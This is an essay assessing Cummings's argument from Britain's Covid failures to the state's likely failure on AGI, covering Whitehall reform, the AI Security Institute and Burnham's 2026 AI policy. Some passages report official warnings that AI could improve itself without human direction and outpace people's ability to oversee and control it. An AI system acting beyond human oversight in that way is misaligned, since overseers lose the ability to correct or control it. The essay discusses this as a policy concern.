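Cummings (2026) went further in his most recent statement, *AI and power*, a Substack post of 30 October that followed a visit to the San Francisco Bay Area. He wrote that attempts by "the old regimes" to regulate AI "will probably generally do more harm than good". He expected AI to cause more destruction than optimists think, and hoped it would hasten the end of those regimes. On 6 October OpenAI had posted hundreds of solutions to mathematical problems, many of them important and long unsolved. The next day he looked for coverage in the main British and American news outlets and found almost none. Only weeks before, he said, many political and academic experts had still been laughing at AI's "hallucinations".

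Cummings called his own views in the post "highly incoherent", and said he sympathised with people who are very hostile to one another. His 2024 and 2026 claims are in tension. A government that cannot cope with AI might make no difference, whereas one whose rules do more harm than good would be better off doing nothing. Covid gives little support to the stronger claim that the rules do more harm than good, since his main complaint about early 2020 was that the government acted too late. The best Covid evidence for it is probably the purchasing restrictions that led the health department to turn down ventilators.

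### The argument in steps

Cummings has not laid out the case from Covid to AGI as a formal argument. Put together from these statements, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Britain had expected a pandemic for years, and handling one is simple compared with handling AGI.
2. The British government failed in 2020 because of the design of the state.
3. That design has not changed.
4. AGI is a harder problem, and even the experts building it disagree about it.
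5. Therefore the state will fail on AGI.

Critics have mostly argued with Cummings about government in general, as Maddox did when she called him too sweeping. They have paid little attention to his inference from Covid to AGI, though someone could accept everything he says about 2020 and still reject that inference.

The design of the state was probably only part of the reason Whitehall failed on Covid. To the extent that Johnson was to blame, replacing him was a partial remedy.

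A single failure is also weaker evidence of bad design than it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that a badly designed state would fail in a pandemic nine times out of ten and a reasonably well-designed one half the time. Someone who initially thought Britain equally likely to be either should put the chance of bad design at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%, after seeing it fail. That is cause for concern but far from proof. The more often reasonably well-designed states fail in pandemics, the weaker the evidence from any one failure. Cummings takes the similar failures across the West as evidence of bad design everywhere, but they could equally mean that new pandemics are very hard to handle.

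Failure at an easier problem implies failure at a harder one only if both require the same abilities. Governments facing either a pandemic or AGI clearly need to understand exponential growth, listen to technical people outside the usual circle and act before the evidence is complete. Whitehall was bad at all of this in February 2020. But the same state built the furlough scheme in a month and started the Vaccine Taskforce that spring, so the argument depends heavily on which abilities AGI will require.

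### How AGI differs from a pandemic

Governments employ many of the people who know most about pandemics, or can call on them through bodies like SAGE, but private companies have most of the knowledge about AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a report on how the US government might run AGI development itself, describes the current work as mainly private, with minimal oversight. The AI Security Institute, the British body that tests advanced models, needs developers to give it early access. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) reports that Washington had asked American companies to withhold new models from the Institute, and had dropped the request by October 2026. A better-organised Whitehall would have had the same difficulty getting access.

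AGI also differs from Covid in its timing. Covid gave governments feedback within weeks, and Britain could get the lockdown wrong in March and vaccines right by December. Politicians have had years of public warnings about AGI, which ought to make it easier to prepare, but they may have very little time at the end. In November 2026, the leaders of the AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*, Politics.co.uk).

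This difference strengthens Cummings's argument, because a state's ability to recover from a bad start won't help if the first serious mistake with AGI cannot be undone. He told Patel about a government data project that took two and a half years. The work itself took eight to twelve weeks, and emails about legal permission took the rest. An organisation that slow would struggle with a technology that changes substantially in a few months.

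The most important difference between Covid and AGI may be what a government can order. Johnson could legally confine nearly everyone in England to their homes, but no British prime minister can stop OpenAI or Anthropic from training a model in America. DeepMind is based in London, but Google owns it. Britain can set conditions for selling AI to British customers and try to persuade other governments, but it might do both very well and still not affect the outcome. However, a lockdown required tens of millions of people to change how they lived, while rules on the most advanced AI would at first apply to a handful of companies. The American government could therefore find AGI easier to regulate than Covid in this one respect.

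The argument is somewhat lopsided because Cummings knows the British state from the inside, but the US government's choices will probably matter most.

### Whether Whitehall has changed

Cummings told Patel that the system had gone back to normal after Covid, shutting down the Vaccine Taskforce, sewage monitoring and most of the rapid testing programme. He said that most of the people who had been most wrong received honours and promotions, while almost all of those who had been repeatedly right had left.

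At Oxford, Cummings added the example of a team of data scientists and AI specialists he had set up in No. 10 in 2020, about 30 metres from the prime minister. According to City Journal, he said that on Keir Starmer's first day as prime minister in July 2024, officials handed him a document approving the team's destruction. He said the Cabinet Office was now dismantling the team and pushing its people out. His explanation was that the Cabinet Office and the Treasury get their power from information, and a prime minister with better data would threaten them.

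The team was not destroyed. At the end of July 2024 it had the equivalent of 21 full-time staff, out of a standing headcount of 25, and a budget of £2.347 million for the year, according to Georgia Gould's answer for the Cabinet Office in UK Parliament's *10 Downing Street* (2024). A second parliamentary answer, published that September, said the team built predictive models, advised the prime minister and tracked the government's progress on its priorities. Both answers came about two months before Cummings spoke, so they do not rule out later cuts. But Rachel Sylvester reported in the *Observer* in September 2025 that Downing Street was bringing 20 outside technology experts into the team.

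Some of Cummings's own recruits may well have been leaving, and the team may have lost influence, which a headcount would not show. In 2024 Labour also moved three other digital units, including the government's AI incubator, from the Cabinet Office to the science and technology department, according to Civil Service World's *'On reflection I feel more optimistic'*. That was a separate change and did not close the units. Sylvester does offer Cummings some support, reporting that only 10 of the 1,500 people who took part in a Downing Street AI competition to find talented officials passed the maths test.

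The AI Security Institute is the best evidence that Whitehall learned something from Covid. In 2023, Rishi Sunak's government set up an AI taskforce modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce and appointed an outsider, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, as chair. Cummings had recommended Hogarth's essay *AI nationalism* in his 2019 post. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute later that year and took its present name in 2025. Unlike the Vaccine Taskforce, it has survived two changes of prime minister. Its current director, Henry de Zoete, worked on the Vote Leave campaign that Cummings ran, so Whitehall has not entirely shut out his kind of people. Still, the Institute's experts can test a model and tell ministers that it is dangerous, but they have no power to stop a company from releasing it.

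The departments around it have been less stable. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, abolished the science and technology department and divided its work three ways. Responsibility for AI went to the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to the Institute for Government. In August an official, Ollie Ilott, took charge of an AI Taskforce in the new office, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). This brings AI closer to the prime minister, roughly where Cummings would want it. But reorganisations take time. A critic quoted in Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* complained that this one came while AI was advancing at "lightning speed", and doubted that a single minister could coordinate AI policy across government.

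### Burnham's evidence to MPs

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of Commons select committee chairs, that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", by which he meant the point at which AI systems could improve themselves without human direction. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs, published the exchange as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham read out parts of a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. Its leaders believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. According to Self, they also wrote that "there is no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

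Technical experts inside the state wrote to the prime minister without hiding their uncertainty, and he published their letter the next day. This was very different from early 2020, when SAGE's papers were secret and Johnson did not take the virus seriously. But Burnham also had to rely on the companies. He told Byrne that his warning came partly from conversations with the leading AI laboratories, where some people were worried and thought governments should intervene. Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham's experts can therefore tell him a good deal, but only if companies keep sharing information with them.

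He was on weaker ground when it came to action. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants countries to agree on four principles:

- People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
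- AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government asked the companies only to be transparent, and offered to help evaluate their models. The announcement did not specify what level of capability would be too dangerous, or what Britain would do if a company reached it.

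This is much closer to the coronavirus action plan of 3 March 2020, which Ben Warner called a press release, than to the overbearing regulation Cummings warned about in October. The comparison is a little unfair, since a prime minister who cannot command the companies has to start by persuading other governments. The Institute is also due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. In December the Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* was still asking what Burnham's government could do to deal with the risks.

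Attackers had recently hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested they had used AI tools. He told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He then asked the Cabinet Secretary for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, and the Prime Minister's Office promised a separate review of whether new cyber security rules should cover government services. As with the pandemic plans in March 2020, the centre of government asked departments how prepared they were after the trouble had started.

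## His plans for rebuilding the state, and the objections

Cummings's proposals range from publishing more documents to replacing whole institutions. He presented the milder ones to MPs in May 2021 as lessons from Covid, not as preparation for AGI. They follow from his diagnosis that the problem is how the state distributes information, jobs and power, which a better Health Secretary would not change.

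### Publishing the advice

According to the House of Commons transcript, Cummings wanted the government to publish scientific advice unless it had a specific national security reason not to. He also wanted it to make public the plans behind the national risk register and the reasoning behind COBR's decisions. Outsiders could then challenge weak assumptions before ministers had to act on them.

Cummings met little resistance when he suggested this in the second week of March 2020. Vallance agreed that the government should publish even the code for the models, and Cummings remembered no objection from SAGE. But by then it was too late to help. Nobody had seen a need to ask for publication in January, which is a good argument for making it the default.

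People who expect an audience may hold the real discussion elsewhere. Cummings himself kept sensitive conversations out of COBR because it leaked. When Greg Clark asked him, for the sake of openness, to publish his messages to journalists, Cummings would agree only to look through them and share any he thought significant, since the journalists had assumed they were private. Officials could make the same argument against publishing frank advice to a minister.

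His exception for national security might also be large. An attacker could learn where defences are weak from a plan for responding to an anthrax attack, and a test showing how an AI model could help someone make a weapon is just as sensitive.

### Opening jobs to outsiders

Cummings told the MPs that if the civil service could make only one change, it should open more than 99% of its jobs to outside applicants by default, except for a few national security posts. He thought this would bring in the skills that No. 10 had to find in a hurry in 2020.

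Few people object to the principle of advertising jobs externally by default. According to Barnard's *Recruitment matters*, an article in *The Spectator*, this had been government policy for all senior jobs since 2016, but permanent secretaries could make exceptions. Steve Barclay, Johnson's chief of staff, ended the exceptions about 18 months after Cummings left. Cummings wanted the same default for the whole service, but he found the system closed even though the policy covered its top jobs throughout his time in Downing Street.

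Advertising jobs externally achieves little if departments are not hiring or outsiders cannot understand the application. Barclay made his change while ministers were planning to cut more than 90,000 civil service jobs. In 2026 the Institute for Government was still calling for all roles to be advertised externally. It complained that recruitment freezes excluded outsiders and that "success profiles", the framework civil servants use to assess candidates, confused anyone who had not worked in government.

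Cummings can claim little credit for the change to senior posts, which politicians and think tanks had wanted for years. The Institute for Government's *Bringing in the best* notes that the 2021 Declaration on Government Reform, which ministers issued after he left, called for more external recruits. In 2023 the minister Jeremy Quin promised to open the civil service more to outsiders, which the Institute for Government's *Revamping government reform* (2023) welcomed.

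### Choosing and dismissing a team

Cummings also wants the people in charge to be able to pick their teams and dismiss those who fail. He told Patel that a Defence Secretary can dismiss only the three advisers he or she brought in. Only the prime minister can order the removal of a senior official, and even then lawyers may get involved. As a result, problems that a department should solve end up in No. 10. In March 2020, sending planes to China for protective equipment required the prime minister's authority. Cummings told the MPs that if Bill Gates were given a job in Whitehall, he would ask how he could manage people he could neither choose nor fire.

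The obvious danger in Cummings's plans is patronage. He admires the Whitehall of William Pitt the Younger, prime minister during the wars with revolutionary France, but ministers of that period handed out jobs through personal connections. Antonia Romeo, the current Cabinet Secretary, recalled in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (2026) that the Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854 founded the modern civil service because patronage was failing to attract the best people. The 1854 report recommended recruitment by examination and promotion on merit.

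Open competition would guard against patronage, but it is hard to combine with letting managers choose their teams. Ministers who had to accept the winner would not really be picking their teams, and if they could appoint anyone, the competition would be unnecessary. Kate Bingham got the Vaccine Taskforce job without an open competition.

Prime ministers already have an almost free choice of Cabinet Secretary, and the results are not encouraging. Martin Stanley, who keeps an online history of Whitehall reform, argues in *Civil Service Reform 28* that prime ministers seem to have chosen the last four mainly for their compatibility with the prime minister. He thinks they had less relevant experience than their predecessors, and that some did not stay long enough to learn the job. Keir Starmer dismissed Chris Wormald in February 2026, after about 14 months. Cummings could reply that changing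 one person at the top leaves everyone below in place, and that Wormald's replacement, Romeo, had been a civil servant for more than 25 years.

The power to dismiss would also pass to governments that Cummings does not like. Romeo's published objectives include acting as a guardian of the constitution. Stanley welcomes this, but points out that a populist government could sack her on its first day.

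### One person in charge

At the hearing, Laura Trott, a Conservative MP, asked who in government was responsible for watching for future pandemics. Cummings said nobody could answer that, and that a well-run organisation would have put "a kind of dictator" in charge of the Covid response. He said that if he had been prime minister, he would have chosen Marc Warner of Faculty. Warner would have had "as close to kingly authority as the state has legally", including the power to move or fire anybody, and would have pushed at the limits of the law.

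The authority would come from the prime minister. Cummings told Patel that a prime minister can, to some extent, lend it to someone else, because old powers of the Crown allow the government to do many things without asking Parliament. He cited the Vaccine Taskforce as an example. But he said this works only if the prime minister visibly backs the person in charge and is willing to remove officials who refuse to cooperate.

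Warner is an awkward choice because he would have had near-total power over the NHS, which was also his company's customer. He might have behaved perfectly, but rules on conflicts of interest exist because nobody can know that beforehand. Sam Freedman, who worked closely with Cummings between 2009 and 2013, partly at the Department for Education, makes the general point in *What Dominic Cummings Gets Wrong* (2022). He believes Cummings acted in good faith when he overrode procurement rules to get protective equipment, but says the rules are there for people who act in bad faith, and gives the example of Owen Paterson, an MP who lobbied for the testing company Randox.

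A single leader can also be wrong. If Johnson had appointed one in February 2020, he would probably have chosen someone who shared the view of nearly everyone around him that suppressing the virus would only make the winter worse. That person could have carried out the wrong plan more efficiently. Publishing the advice, Cummings's mildest proposal, would reduce this danger, so the proposal for a single leader depends heavily on it.

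Test and Trace was a partial trial of the idea. Cummings said he and the Cabinet Secretary took testing away from Hancock and gave it to a separate agency, whose head would answer directly to the prime minister and the Cabinet Secretary. The agency still performed badly. Cummings blamed its late start and Hancock, who he said had disrupted the work in April 2020 to hit a public target of 100,000 tests a day. He may be right, but his explanation means that a direct line to the prime minister was not enough.

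A more basic objection is that Cummings's reforms would give more power to whoever holds the top jobs, even though he thinks the wrong people can end up in them. He told the MPs that Johnson was unfit to lead the country through the pandemic, and that any system offering voters a choice between Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn had gone badly wrong. He also called it "completely crackers" that someone like himself had held such a senior position. By autumn 2020 Vallance and Whitty were warning Johnson plainly, but he still refused to lock down, and a prime minister with more power would have been just as free to refuse.

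Cummings said he had been trying to build a structure around Johnson to stop bad decisions and push others through "against his wishes". He was using the kind of obstruction he criticises in officials. He would presumably answer that better people have to reach No. 10, which explains why his plans extend beyond the civil service.

### Replacing institutions and parties

Cummings doubts that failing institutions can reform themselves. He would rather build a new body beside the old one, as with the Vaccine Taskforce, and then close the old one. He thinks governments should close and refound institutions routinely. He has also proposed a "startup party", run by people who have built things outside politics, to replace the Conservatives.

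His most detailed plan of this sort was for America. Freedman quotes a Substack post in which Cummings proposed that a small team, costing less than $2–3 million, should work out how the next president could control the government and who the candidate should be. The team would work away from Washington and independently of any candidate, then "disappear in a puff of smoke" so that it did not become another institution defending its own existence.

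Freedman accepts much of the diagnosis behind this plan, but thinks Cummings never asks why institutions behave as they do. He argues that a replacement for the Pentagon would still have to collect intelligence in a democracy and recruit from the same limited group of experts, who would bring their old assumptions with them. Stanley similarly says that a government could easily abolish the Cabinet Office, which Cummings hates, but someone would still have to do most of its work.

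A new party would face the same electoral pressures as the existing ones. Freedman argues that voting systems like America's can make clever people feel they have to say foolish things, and Britain's system also rewards the winner in each district. Engineers and founders who stood for Parliament would need to win the same seats, and might soon sound like the politicians they replaced.

Still, Freedman's objection does not rule out every new institution. Hancock's department and the Vaccine Taskforce drew on much the same pool of British scientists and officials, and the Taskforce did better partly because it had a narrow goal and its own budget. A new body is most likely to help when the old one's problem is its remit or its procedures.

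### What his models have in common

Cummings most often cites the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and Singapore as successes. Freedman noticed that Cummings's favourite examples come from the American military or from one-party states. Most were long technical programmes with little public scrutiny, and politicians mainly provided the money. None was a major social reform, which Freedman takes as a warning that what Cummings wants may be impossible in a British democracy.

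At the Department for Education, Cummings wanted to free academies, state schools outside local council control, from nearly all regulation and judge them by exam results. He also wanted to scrap GCSEs, the exams taken at about 16, in every subject except English and maths, because he thought they made schools waste time on pointless requirements. Freedman thought schools would then neglect the other subjects. One school leader told the department that if the country had enough brilliant head teachers to make the reforms work, it would not need the reforms. Freedman complains that Cummings sees how rules hold back the best performers but misses how they restrain the worst.

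Freedman goes too far when he concludes that rules and processes matter more than brilliant people. The health department had plenty of processes in March 2020, yet it was turning down ventilators. His distinction between technical programmes and social reforms is more useful, because preparing for AGI would involve both. Testing models and protecting them from theft are technical jobs with fairly clear goals, and a small expert team with money and authority could do them well. Deciding who should control very powerful systems, or how to support people who lose their work, is much more like social reform. Restraining a reckless company would require the kind of rule that Freedman defends.

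### His record as a reformer

Cummings had 16 months in Downing Street to try some of this, and he changed fairly little. His attempt to reorganise the No. 10 offices failed. He began weekly meetings on procurement reform in January 2020 but abandoned them when Covid took over. He told Patel that in the summer of 2019 No. 10 had no system that let three people edit a press release together. Officials argued for months over whether Google Docs or Microsoft Teams was safer from Chinese and Russian spies. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, eventually built a system, but he said No. 10 and the Cabinet Office were still fighting over the choice in 2023.

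He did leave a data team in No. 10, and told the MPs that Covid had sped up parts of his agenda by exposing the lack of skills. He had also been working with the Cabinet Secretary on a new system for handling crises, and could only hope that the work had continued after he left.

Stanley lists Cummings among Downing Street aides who were "hopeless managers" and attracted unwelcome attention. He contrasts them with chiefs of staff such as Jonathan Powell, who worked within existing structures and avoided publicity. Cummings told the MPs that he knew how to build and manage teams, and that stories about his bad relations with officials were almost entirely nonsense. The Covid Inquiry's later findings about fear and distrust in No. 10 make that hard to accept.

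His supporters can say that his failure to change Whitehall shows how strongly it resists change, and the file-sharing episode suggests there is some truth in this. But if either success or failure would prove him right, his record cannot count as evidence for or against his argument.

Much of the resistance also came from Johnson. In January 2020 Cummings wanted to judge ministers by whether their departments met a few set goals, and to stop them chasing publicity. Johnson, who had just won a majority of 80, wanted to make peace with the media. Cummings said his influence began to fade on election night. None of his proposals deals with how a reformer who depends on one politician's backing can keep it.

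### What governments have done since

Some changes in 2026 look like ones Cummings had asked for. In July, Burnham's government put Romeo in charge of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (2026). Cummings had earlier discussed moving the prime minister's team into the Cabinet Office building. Starmer's advisers liked that idea too, but the BBC's *Starmer and Dominic Cummings now agree on one thing* reported that it would probably remain an aspiration.

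The new office is closer to a proposal from a commission set up by the Institute for Government (2024) than to Cummings's ideas. The commission had proposed merging No. 10 and parts of the Cabinet Office into a Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, with a separate department for the civil service. The office's resemblance to Cummings's ideas is therefore poor evidence that he inspired the change. Stanley has warned that a stronger centre could also weaken Cabinet government, in which ministers take decisions collectively.

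Darren Jones, then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, announced in *Move fast fix things* that departments would cut internal checks from April 2026. Cummings had complained about such checks for years, but so had many others.

In June, Civil Service World's *Cab sec review of civil service set to report findings in early 2027* (2026) reported that Romeo was leading a review of the organisation and performance of the permanent civil service. In July she launched a wider programme called Future Civil Service. Markson's *Civil service recruitment* (2026) reports that the programme will replace success profiles with a model based on skills and expertise, and that officials are considering a new way for people to join mid-career.

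On 10 November Romeo explained her thinking in a lecture at the London School of Economics, with Burnham in the audience. She recalled that in her first week as a civil servant, the facilities team found it had overestimated her rank and swapped her six chairs with arms for four without. She said the future civil service must look very different, but should keep its impartiality and other traditional values. In the lecture's title she promised to "rewire" the state. Cummings also talks about "wiring", but ministers had been using the metaphor too.

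The day before the lecture, Hill (2026) wrote in *Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall* that civil servants were tired of reforms that had promised too much and delivered too little. Romeo called the need for change a "burning platform", and the Institute for Government's *Antonia Romeo now needs reforms to match her rhetoric* urged her to act on the warning quickly. Her programme's five priorities are recruitment, talent, capability reviews, performance management and AI. They do not include giving ministers the power to choose and dismiss their officials, which Cummings considers essential.
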